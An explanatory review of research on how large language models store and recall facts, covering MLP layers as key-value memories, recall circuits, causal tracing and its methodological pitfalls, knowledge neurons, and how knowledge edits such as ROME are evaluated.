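# Knowledge mechanisms in large language models: a research agenda for explainable, controllable and safe knowledge

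## What the research agenda proposes

Large language models are neural networks that learn many facts while being trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", a model will continue with "Paris" without consulting a database or document. Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for what a model can state from its weights alone. Research on knowledge mechanisms studies how the weights, and the computations that run on them, produce such answers.

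People might want to see how a model arrives at "Paris" as the location of the Eiffel Tower, if only to judge when to trust it. They might also want to change a model's answer, since facts go out of date and models also learn wrong ones. Or they might want to remove information, such as a private person's home address. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses a test in which a model must stop giving out such an address and answer "I don't know" instead.

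Developers could try to change or remove facts by training the model further, but Zhang and colleagues point out that retraining is slow and expensive, and that fine-tuning (a shorter round of training on new data) often makes a model lose things it had learned. Researchers hope that understanding the mechanism will let them make smaller changes with fewer side effects. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey by Wang, Yao and colleagues, sets out this hope most fully. Most of the team works at Zhejiang University in China, and several members also helped write the study by Zhang and colleagues, so the case for the agenda and some of the main tests of it come from the same group.

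### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, or layers, that have the same design but different weights. After the last block, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Researchers call each token's running vector the residual stream, because each block adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it.

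A block has two parts, the attention heads and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head scores how relevant the earlier tokens are and uses the scores to take a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. Information about "Eiffel Tower" can therefore reach the last word of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The MLP layer works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

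Wang and colleagues write the whole block as:

h(l+1) = h(l) + MLP( h(l) + Attention( h(l) ) )

Here h(l) is the vector that enters block l, and h(l+1) is the vector that leaves it. The attention heads gather information from other tokens, and the block adds this to h(l). The MLP layer then processes the sum, and the block adds the result to the stream.

This is a simplification. Taken literally, it would mean that nothing from the attention heads gets into the stream until the MLP layer has processed it. A fuller version appears in a paper by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which introduced an influential editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). In the same notation, with a for the output of the attention heads and m for the output of the MLP layer, their block is:

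h(l+1) = h(l) + a + m

Attention and the MLP layer both write directly to the stream, and a normalization step rescales the MLP layer's input. The missing term matters when looking for a fact, because an attention head can carry information towards the answer without the MLP layer in its own block. Some models also run the two parts side by side, including GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model on which much of the early editing work relies.

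### What counts as knowing a fact

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). To test a model, they turn the subject and relation into a prompt and have the model supply the object.

Wang and colleagues build their definition of knowledge on this. Let T be the set of correct answers, which for the Eiffel Tower might include "Paris" and "Paris, France". If the model's output t belongs to T, then the model "masters" the fact. Anyone can check this without opening up the model, but the definition is quite weak. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can answer one wording of the question correctly and another wrongly. A model that answered "Paris" for every famous tower would pass. The test also doesn't cover what follows from the fact, such as which country the tower is in. The project page for *Locating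 and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* distinguishes knowing a fact from uttering words by rote, because knowledge carries over to new contexts. By that standard, the survey's definition mostly tests whether a model can utter the right answer.

A model can also fail the test even though its weights hold the answer. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who found that a model may memorize a fact and still be unable to produce it on request if the training text did not present it in enough different ways. This complicates attempts to remove knowledge, because a model that stops answering "Paris" no longer masters the fact in the survey's sense but may still store it.

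The survey's second definition applies to components inside the model, such as neurons and attention heads. A component "represents" a fact if a method of analysis can extract a correct answer from it. Whether a component qualifies therefore depends partly on the method.

### The five hypotheses

The survey divides its subject into how a model uses knowledge at a given moment and how that knowledge changes over time. For the first part, Wang and colleagues borrow from Bloom's taxonomy, which educators use to rank cognitive tasks by difficulty, to define three levels: memorization, comprehension and application, and creation. They then propose five hypotheses, some with much more evidence than others.

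Two of these hypotheses concern memorization. The modular region hypothesis is that separate parts of the network, such as particular MLP layers or attention heads, encode particular pieces of knowledge. One supporting finding is that a single neuron in GPT-2 Large can make the model produce "an" or "a". The connection hypothesis is that the links between components represent knowledge, and that researchers should look for whole knowledge circuits instead of isolated parts. The survey presents this as a correction, on the grounds that the modular view ignores how regions work together. Which hypothesis is right affects how a fact can be changed. If one region holds the location of the Eiffel Tower, changing that region should be enough, but if the fact depends on a path through many components, a local change might leave part of the path as it was.

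According to the reuse hypothesis, which covers comprehension and application, a model reasoning with a fact uses some of the same components that it uses to recall it. The survey cites work on two-step questions, in which the model reuses the circuit for the first step. If this holds generally, correcting a stored fact should also correct the conclusions that a model draws from it, a testable prediction that is important for editing.

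The extrapolation hypothesis is that models may create new knowledge by extending what they have learned beyond known cases. The argument for it relies heavily on analogies with human creativity and brain plasticity, and leaves open how a model would tell a valuable novelty from a worthless one.

Finally, the dynamic intelligence hypothesis is that conflict and integration occur together as a model's knowledge changes. During training, for instance, common facts can overwrite rare ones, and later training can introduce information that contradicts what the model learned earlier. Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to groups of models that debate one another, where a model may give up a correct answer because most of the others disagree.

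According to the research agenda, all five hypotheses need further validation, and others might work equally well. Research on editing and removing facts depends mainly on the two about memorization, and to some extent on reuse.

### The promised gains

Wang and colleagues expect the study of knowledge mechanisms to make models more efficient and more trustworthy. Their most direct example of efficiency is Memory³, a design that sorts knowledge by how often the model uses it. Some goes into the weights, some into a separate explicit memory, and some stays in outside documents, so the model can be smaller. They also point to knowledge editing, which could spare developers a full retraining, and to model merging, which combines several specialized models by doing arithmetic on their weights.

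Some of these gains don't depend on knowing how a model recalls a fact. Task Arithmetic, a merging method the survey describes, calculates how training on each task changed the model's weights as a whole and adds those changes together, so a developer can use it without knowing where a given fact is stored. The gains can also conflict, since compressing a model to save memory often makes editing and merging less successful.

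The argument about trustworthiness has a closer connection to mechanisms. The survey cites studies that trace toxic output to particular parameters, or "toxic regions". Standard safety training seems to route around these regions and leave them intact, which might help explain why users can still provoke harmful answers with the right prompt. If so, a developer who could find the regions could deal with them directly. The survey discusses several ways of doing this, and reports a drawback for each:

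- Unlearning aims to make a model forget private or toxic material, but tends to take valuable knowledge with it.
- Knowledge editing can switch off or rewrite the responsible parameters, but edits often fail to carry over to questions that take several steps, and may damage the model's general abilities.
- Steering, which the survey calls representation editing, changes the model's internal states instead of its weights, but needs careful tuning for each task.
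- Developers could design models from the start so that their parts are easier to tell apart, but this takes substantial resources, and nobody knows whether such a model could match the abilities of an ordinary one.

### Doubts within the survey

The survey describes models' knowledge as fragile and connects this fragility to hallucination (confident statements that are false), contradictory answers and failures of reasoning. It attributes the fragility mainly to training data in which some facts appear too rarely, or in too few forms, for models to learn them robustly. It adds that later interventions can make the problem worse; editing, for example, amplifies conflicts between facts.

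This diagnosis is slightly at odds with the rest of the agenda. If poor data is the main cause of fragile knowledge, the obvious remedy is better data, which a developer could supply without studying the model's neurons. Mechanistic work might still help to explain individual failures. For example, the survey cites findings that some hallucinations occur when the attention heads that should move the answer into place are missing, but such findings don't necessarily provide a way to repair the failures.

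Localization, the attempt to identify which parts of a model hold a given fact, is also in doubt. Wang and colleagues report that different methods pick out different components for the same knowledge, and that critics have found these components to be of little use in practice. One reply is that a model may keep several copies of a fact, so two methods could disagree and both be right. Zhang and colleagues also found that one common family of methods tended to pick out areas related to the entity rather than the whole fact. In the running example, such a method would find where the model processes "Eiffel Tower" but not where it stores the tower's location.

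### How to tell whether an edit worked

An edit replaces the object of a triple, so that (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris) becomes (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Rome). The false fact is useful for testing because a model is unlikely to have learned it in training. The project page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* describes this edit, made with a small change to the weights of GPT-J. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the limits of the method, reports that the edited model gives directions past the Colosseum when asked how to get to the Eiffel Tower. The model is clearly doing more than repeating one sentence, but the post warns against concluding that it has rebuilt its whole understanding of the fact.

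Researchers use four measures of whether an edit succeeded. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, gave formulas for reliability, generality (which they call generalization) and locality, and added portability because they thought the existing tests were too easy. Each measure is the share of test questions on which the edited model behaves as it should.

| Measure | What the edited model should do | Test question | Answer that passes |
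|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Give the new answer to the prompt used for the edit | The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of … | Rome |
| Generality | Give the new answer when the wording changes | Which city would you visit to see the Eiffel Tower? | Rome |
| Locality | Give the same answer as before to unrelated questions | Which city is the Louvre in? | Paris, if that was the answer before the edit |
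| Portability | Give answers that follow from the new fact | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy |

Locality compares the edited model's answers with the original model's, not with the truth. If the original model wrongly placed the Louvre in Lyon, the edited model would have to do the same. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) note in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* that the set of possible inputs may be infinite. Researchers therefore have to test a sample of unrelated questions, and how informative a locality score is depends on which questions they choose.

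To test portability, Yao and colleagues ask questions that require inferences like the one in the table, replace the subject with another name for it, and ask the question in reverse. The reverse test only makes sense for some relations, such as those that pair one subject with one object. Asking which tower is in Rome wouldn't work here, because Rome has many towers.

The last two measures are in tension, and the formal definitions do not resolve it. Zhang and colleagues define an edit as one that changes one piece of knowledge and leaves every other piece as it was. Read strictly, this means the edited model should still place the Eiffel Tower in France, since that is a different fact. Portability requires the model to stop placing it there. In practice, someone has to decide which facts depend on the edit, and for a real fact with many connections, that is a matter of judgment.

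A single high score can be misleading. Yao and colleagues edited GPT-J with false facts from the CounterFact dataset, and compared ROME with ordinary fine-tuning of the one layer that ROME changes. Fine-tuning scored 99.9 percent on reliability and 97.5 percent on generality, but only 1.0 percent on locality, meaning it altered almost every answer it should have left alone. ROME scored 99.8, 86.6 and 93.6 percent on the same three measures. But ROME-edited models correctly answered only about 51 percent of the team's questions that required one step of inference from the new fact.

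The agenda's supporters expect that people who understand how a model produces a fact will be able to change or remove it more dependably than people who simply train the model towards the answer they want. ROME and the method it was compared with changed the same layer, so knowing where to edit can't by itself explain ROME's advantage in locality. How ROME makes the change must matter too. Even so, its edits often fail to carry over to facts that depend on the edited one.

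## How a model stores a fact and recalls it

ROME rewrites part of an MLP layer, also called a feed-forward layer. This makes sense only if these layers are involved in storing facts. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) gives an influential argument that they are. They contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, so they would have room to store many facts.

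### MLP layers as key-value memories

A key-value memory is a store in which each entry has two parts. The key determines which inputs activate the entry, and the value is what the entry then contributes to the output. Geva and colleagues pointed out that an MLP layer has almost exactly this form. The first weight matrix supplies the keys and the second supplies the values:

MLP(x) = f(x · k1) v1 + f(x · k2) v2 + … + f(x · kn) vn

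Here x is the token's vector, and each key k has a value v. The number of keys, n, is typically four times the number of entries in x. The dot product x · k multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the input resembles the key. The function f is the layer's nonlinear step, which in its simplest version turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The formula omits some constant terms, which *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes.

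Suppose the vector for the token "Ireland" is (2, 1, −1) and the layer has only three memories. For simplicity, let the three numbers in each value stand for how strongly it promotes the words "Dublin", "Irish" and "Tokyo".

| Memory | Key | Match with (2, 1, −1) | Weight after f | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 | (2, 1, 0) | (6, 3, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
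| 3 | (0, 1, 2) | −1 | 0 | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (7, 3, 1), so "Dublin" gets the highest score. The third memory would have greatly raised the score for "Tokyo", but its key does not match the input. In a real model, the vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, and a value gives scores for words only after the model converts it.

Geva and colleagues tested this account on a model with 247 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It had 16 layers with 4,096 keys each. The researchers took a random sample of 160 keys, found the 25 training passages that best matched each key, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Passages matching keys in the lower layers often just ended in the same word, such as "substitutes", while those matching keys in the upper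 layers were more likely to share a topic, such as television shows.

The values were harder to interpret. The team converted each value into a ranking of possible next words and checked whether the top word matched the one that came next in the key's best-matching passage. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers. In the higher layers, the match rate rose to about 3.5 percent, which is far above the 0.0004 percent expected from guessing but still low for reading facts off individual memories.

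A typical input also activated hundreds of memories in each layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the word the layer favoured most was not the top word of any single memory. So even if MLP layers are key-value memories, their output is usually a blend of many entries, and no single entry has to contain "Dublin". The experiments also studied text patterns, which might or might not be facts. A 2022 follow-up by Mor Geva and different co-authors, which Wang and colleagues summarize, found that MLP layers promote groups of related words, such as units of measurement.

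### From "Ireland" to "Dublin"

An MLP layer works on one token at a time, so it can't connect a question to its answer without help. Given "The capital of Ireland is", a model has to produce "Dublin" at the last token, "is", whose vector starts out with no information about Ireland. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the information gets there. They used GPT-J and a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and gave each about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. They concluded that recall has three steps, which Wang and colleagues apply to the Irish example:

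1. Early MLP layers enrich the vector for "Ireland" with many facts about the country.
2. Attention heads carry the relation, "capital of", to the last token.
3. In later layers, attention heads use the relation to extract "Dublin" from the vector for "Ireland" and write it to the last token.

Geva and colleagues examined what a subject's vector contained by converting it into a ranking of words, as though it were the model's final output. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. When the team set the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero, this share fell by about 88 percent. Doing the same to the attention heads reduced it by less than 30 percent, which suggests that the MLP layers add most of the information about the subject.

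The evidence for the other two steps comes from blocking the last token's access to other tokens across several layers at a time. Blocking access to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking access to the rest of the prompt in earlier layers reduced it by 35 to 45 percent. Because those layers come earlier, Geva and colleagues think the relation reaches the last token first.

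The heads also seem to select the answer rather than copy whatever is most prominent. In 68 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, the model's final answer was the top word in the combined output of the attention heads in at least one layer. That word ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector. These rankings are approximate, especially in early layers, but the gap is large.

Geva and colleagues found that when attention heads extracted an answer, the weights of one of the heads already linked the subject to that answer in 30 percent of cases in GPT-2 and 39 percent in GPT-J. Part of what connects Ireland to Dublin may therefore lie in the attention heads, where methods that edit only MLP layers would not change it.

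### Other accounts of recall

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) describes a different process in GPT-2, OPT and Llama-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. As Wang and colleagues summarize it, attention heads move the subject itself to the last token, and MLP layers then apply the relation. The token "is" first receives "Ireland", and an MLP layer turns it into "Dublin". In the three-step account, the MLP layers act mostly earlier, at the token "Ireland", and attention heads then move the answer to the last token.

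Both accounts could be right for some prompts. Geva and colleagues also found that in 31 percent of their GPT-2 prompts, the answer was the top word in an MLP layer's output at the last token. The survey cites Lv and colleagues for attention heads that map countries to their capitals, and such heads fit the three-step account better than the one Lv and colleagues propose.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, argue that models combine several routes to the same answer. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Since every component adds its output to the residual stream, researchers can estimate how much each one contributes directly to the score of a given word. At the last token, Chughtai and colleagues found four kinds of contribution:

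- Subject heads read from the subject and promote facts about it. For Ireland, these might include "Dublin" but also "Irish".
- Relation heads read from the relation and promote many possible answers, such as "Dublin", "London" and "Rome".
- Mixed heads read from both.
- MLP layers promote many possible answers to the relation, without favouring the correct one.

None of these has to produce the right answer alone. The subject raises the score of "Irish" and the relation raises the score of "Rome", but both raise the score of "Dublin", so it scores highest. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. The total starts at −1.5, and 1 is added if the number is divisible by 2 and another 1 if it is divisible by 3. The total is positive only for multiples of 6, which neither test could identify alone.

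Subject heads often promote facts that have nothing to do with the question. When the question was which country Michael Jordan is from, one promoted "basketball". This suggests that the model doesn't simply look up one fact and output it. However, the dataset was small and the researchers wrote it by hand. They also counted a prompt as correct if the answer was anywhere in the model's top ten words, although it most often ranked first.

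The same work offers a partial explanation for the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". In the route that Chughtai and colleagues describe, the model enriches the vector for A and then extracts B. Strengthening this route does not strengthen one from B to A. They call their evidence for this indirect and suggestive. If they are right, an edit that gives Ireland a new capital probably won't change the model's answer when asked which country that city is the capital of.

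### Knowledge circuits

If several components produce a fact together, it makes sense to study them together. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024), by Yunzhi Yao and several of the survey's other authors, does this by treating the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and the edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another. To find a circuit, researchers usually disable connections one at a time and discard those whose removal makes little difference to the correct answer, and what remains is the circuit. They can then convert each node's output into words to see what it adds.

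According to *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025), a good circuit should reproduce the whole model's behaviour on the relevant facts without the rest of the network. Yao's team tested this by running circuits from GPT-2 Medium on their own and checking whether the right answer was among the top ten words. They built the circuits from facts that the full model already answered correctly, so the full model has a perfect score on those facts by design. The comparison on separate test facts is more informative, and there the team also included random circuits as a baseline.

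According to Wang and colleagues, some circuits match or outperform the full model on their own kind of fact. They suggest that removing the model's other components may remove noise. But a circuit that gives right answers where the full model gives wrong ones isn't reproducing what the full model does, which limits how well it explains the model.

Circuits for similar relations also share components. The survey's examples are a city's country, a person's birthplace and a country's language. This supports the reuse hypothesis, but it could make precise edits harder, because changing a shared component might affect every relation that depends on it.

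### Questions that need two facts

Some questions require a model to combine facts. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could first recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, since the two cities often appear in the same texts. The answer is the same either way, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which method it used.

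In 2025, Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace how features inside a model influence one another on a single prompt. In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, "Dallas" activated features related to Texas, and these combined with features related to capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seemed to use both at once.

To draw such a graph, researchers replace part of the model with an approximation that is easier to interpret. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about the real model, and Anthropic's researchers tested it by changing the model's internal states. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". A model that relied only on a direct link between Dallas and Austin should not have responded this way. The result is good evidence that the model took an intermediate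 step on this prompt, but it doesn't show how often models do so.

### Differences between models

Much of the early evidence comes from GPT-2 and GPT-J, which date from 2019 and 2021. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with up to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they used 100 facts that it recalled correctly.

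The researchers first used causal tracing, which disrupts the subject and then restores parts of the model's normal computation to see which bring the answer back. In most GPT and LLaMA models, early MLP layers had the largest effect, as earlier work would suggest. But in Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models based on Qwen, early attention layers also had a large effect. A second test supported the Qwen result. When the researchers set the output of the early attention layers to zero, most Qwen models produced far fewer words related to the subject.

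A third test gave a different result. The team restored the subject's vector but kept one layer in its disrupted state, to see how much of the recovery depended on that layer. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, keeping the most influential attention layer disrupted reduced the recovery by only 8 percent, compared with 84 percent for the most influential MLP layer.

Choe and colleagues attribute this result to a limitation of the test, because information can flow around a disrupted attention layer. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the MLP layer mattered so much. It seems safer to conclude that Qwen models use both kinds of layer, as Choe and colleagues' appendix says of the wider Qwen family. If so, an editing method designed for GPT-J might miss part of the mechanism in Qwen.

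All 17 are dense models, so every token passes through each entire MLP layer. Many of the largest current models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many smaller MLP blocks. Results from dense models can't show whether a mixture-of-experts model would store facts about Ireland in a few experts or across many. They also can't show whether the router would send "Ireland" to different experts depending on how a question is worded. If it did, an edit to one expert might work for some wordings and fail for others.

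In Pythia-2.8b, relation heads promoted roughly the same answers whatever the subject, but Chughtai and colleagues found preliminary signs that this is less true of larger models.

### Redundant paths

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied which layers of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B have to process the subject before the model can answer. They found that enrichment is more complicated than the three-step account might suggest, and is not a single lookup in which one layer finds the fact and adds it to the subject's vector.

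One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They let some layers process the vector for "Angela Merkel" as usual and gave the others vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", the layers that received the Gates vectors were unnecessary. By skipping as many layers as possible at each stage, they found a minimal path, in which every remaining layer is needed to get the answer.

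They did this for 2,000 facts in each model. The average path had about six steps in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the token's initial vector. A third of the paths in LLaMA and 79 percent of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer. The subject's vector was usually ready early, on average around layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, which agrees with earlier work on enrichment.

But the finished vector was not always enough to produce the right answer. When Hochman and colleagues supplied it to all the later layers but kept the Gates vectors in the earlier ones, LLaMA answered correctly only 56 percent of the time and Qwen 44 percent. Later tokens evidently also use unfinished versions of the subject's vector.

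The researchers then extended their search into deeper layers. For about 80 percent of the facts in LLaMA and 83 percent in Qwen, they found a second path that also led to the right answer. These paths were longer and ended much later, around layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. The exact positions depend partly on the method, since the second paths ended several layers deeper when they repeated the search without the conflicting information about Gates.

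A path that works in an experiment might play no part in normal use. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether models ordinarily use these deeper layers to enrich the subject or whether the paths are remnants of training. But even an unused path could be a problem for someone trying to remove a fact, because it might still produce the answer after the main path stops working.

### Superposition and capacity

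Individual neurons are also hard to match with individual facts. One reason is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, three features can share a two-dimensional plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, it registers as −0.5 along each of the other two directions. A function that turns negative numbers into zero removes this interference. But if two features are active with strength 1, each registers at only 0.5. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at the same time.

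Experiments on small artificial networks have produced superposition of this kind. In a language model, it would mean that one neuron responds to several unrelated things and that a feature involves many neurons. But a fact spread across many neurons could still correspond to a single direction, so a model without a "Dublin neuron" could still have a compact representation of Dublin. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders to look for such directions.

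In experiments with artificial facts, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that language models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. At this rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store about 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes.

Choosing Ireland's capital from a list of 200 cities takes a little under 8 bits, which is the capacity of about four parameters. This estimate divides the model's total knowledge by its number of parameters, so it doesn't imply that four particular parameters hold the fact. It would be the same if every fact depended slightly on every weight in the model.

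## How researchers find where knowledge is, and what a finding shows

To find a particular fact in a model, researchers can interfere with the model while it runs and see whether its answer changes, as they do in causal tracing and in the search for knowledge neurons. They can also use probes and sparse autoencoders to look for patterns in the model's internal states without changing them.

### Causal tracing

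Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to work out which layers matter when GPT models recall a fact. The method compares three runs on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" as these enter the model. The rest of the prompt stays the same. The model has lost much of the information about which building is meant, so it will probably get the answer wrong.
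3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but replace one internal state with the version saved from the clean run. The model then carries on without further interference.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored state must carry information the model can use to produce the answer. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer maps where such information is.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give figures for this prompt. The model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. They define the effect of restoring a state as:

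Tracing effect = P(Seattle | noised subject, restored state) − P(Seattle | noised subject)

To compare facts, they divide the tracing effect by the probability lost to the noise, which is 0.923 − 0.001 = 0.922 for the Space Needle. If restoring a state raised the probability to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.461 and the score would be 0.5. A state that made no difference would score 0, and one that fully restored the answer's probability would score 1.

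Most effects are smaller than this. Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that the 48-layer model GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0 percent in the clean run and 8.47 percent in the corrupted run. Restoring a single vector had a large effect in two places. One was at the end of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. The other was at the last token of the subject, around layer 15. The average effect there is 8.7 percentage points according to the paper's main text, but the appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0 percent, which would make the effect about 6.5 points. Either way, restoring one vector recovers between a third and a half of the lost probability.

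That vector contains everything that earlier layers have added to it, so the researchers also restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention separately. Restoring a single layer's output did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention. In a further test, they restored a vector from an early layer but kept the later MLP outputs for that token corrupted. The restored vector then lost its effect, whereas keeping the attention outputs corrupted made no comparable difference. This is the main evidence from causal tracing that MLP layers in the middle of the model help recall facts about a subject.

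These are averages, and individual facts vary. To recall who makes Windows Media Player, GPT-2 XL relied on the MLP layers at "Windows", the first word of the name and not the last. For some prompts, no part of the subject had a strong effect. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found that many peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that common editing methods change. (They also tested whether tracing predicts how well an edit works, and found almost no connection.)

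### How the method affects the result

Researchers must make several choices when they trace a fact. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much these choices matter. Activation patching is a more general name for this kind of tracing.

Researchers can corrupt the subject by adding noise or by replacing it with a similar one, which turns "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in". Zhang and Nanda tried both methods on 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL. The MLP layers showed a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with replacement. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

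Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise not only removes information about the subject but may also stop the model from working normally, because the model never encounters such noise in training. Their evidence comes from prompts like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Certain attention heads normally give 58 percent of their attention to the correct name. When the researchers swapped a name, these heads switched to the other person, as they should. When they added noise instead, the heads gave 26 percent of their attention to one name and 21 percent to the other. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they don't claim that results obtained with noise are false. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise.

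Meng and colleagues had tried other kinds of noise and found similar patterns, though with smaller effects. This suggests that the exact form of the noise isn't crucial, but the concern about using noise at all remains.

Researchers also have to decide how to measure recovery. They can use the probability of "Paris", or the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". With noise, the last token of the subject had 1.74 times the total effect of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by the difference in scores. Meng and colleagues' conclusion that the last token matters most therefore depends partly on the measure.

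Measuring probability can also miss components that make the right answer less likely. If corruption has already reduced the probability to 0.03, restoring a harmful component can't lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda prefer the difference in scores, which has no such floor.

Restoring several layers together also makes the peak look sharper. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring the same layers one by one and adding up the effects. For groups of three, five and ten layers, restoring them together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high. The layers might do something together that none can do alone, or restoring them as a block might stop corrupted information from entering in between. In either case, the result applies to the whole block, so the MLP peak that Meng and colleagues report, centred on layer 17, is the combined effect of layers 13 to 22.

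Finally, the wording of the prompt can move the peak. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, present a tool for exploring localization and editing, and used it to trace a few reworded facts in GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Expected answer | Peak layer |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
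| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |

For the Space Needle, "Seattle" was among the ten words closest to the model's internal state by layer 2 or 3, long before the peak. Benz and colleagues offer these results as a starting point for more systematic tests, since a handful of prompts can't show how common such shifts are. But the shifts are a problem for anyone choosing one layer to edit, because a trace of a single prompt could point to the wrong layer for other wordings.

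### Knowledge neurons

Causal tracing usually identifies layers, which each contain thousands of neurons. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to find the individual neurons that express a fact. They studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". BERT has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or about 37,000 in total. In the key-value account, each neuron's activation is the weight given to one memory.

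The researchers score each neuron with a method called integrated gradients. They raise the neuron's activation from zero to its normal level and add up the resulting changes in the probability of the right answer:

Score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(ta) dt

Here a is the neuron's normal activation, and P(x) is the probability of "Dublin" when the researchers set the activation to x. P′ is the rate at which this probability changes with x, and t runs from 0 to 1. If everything else stays fixed, the score equals P(a) − P(0). For example, a neuron would score 0.2 if the probability of "Dublin" were 0.6 normally and 0.4 with the neuron switched off. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral in 20 steps.

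A high-scoring neuron might respond to the grammar of one prompt and have nothing to do with Ireland. To filter out such neurons, the researchers scored neurons on several wordings of each fact and kept only those that scored highly on most of them. They adjusted the filter until the average for each relation was between two and five neurons, which left an overall average of 4.13 per fact. That average is therefore weak evidence of how many neurons are involved.

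Dai and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect the answer. Setting them to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activation increased it by 31 percent. Neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the attribution method, because a neuron gets a high score only if switching it off makes the answer less likely.

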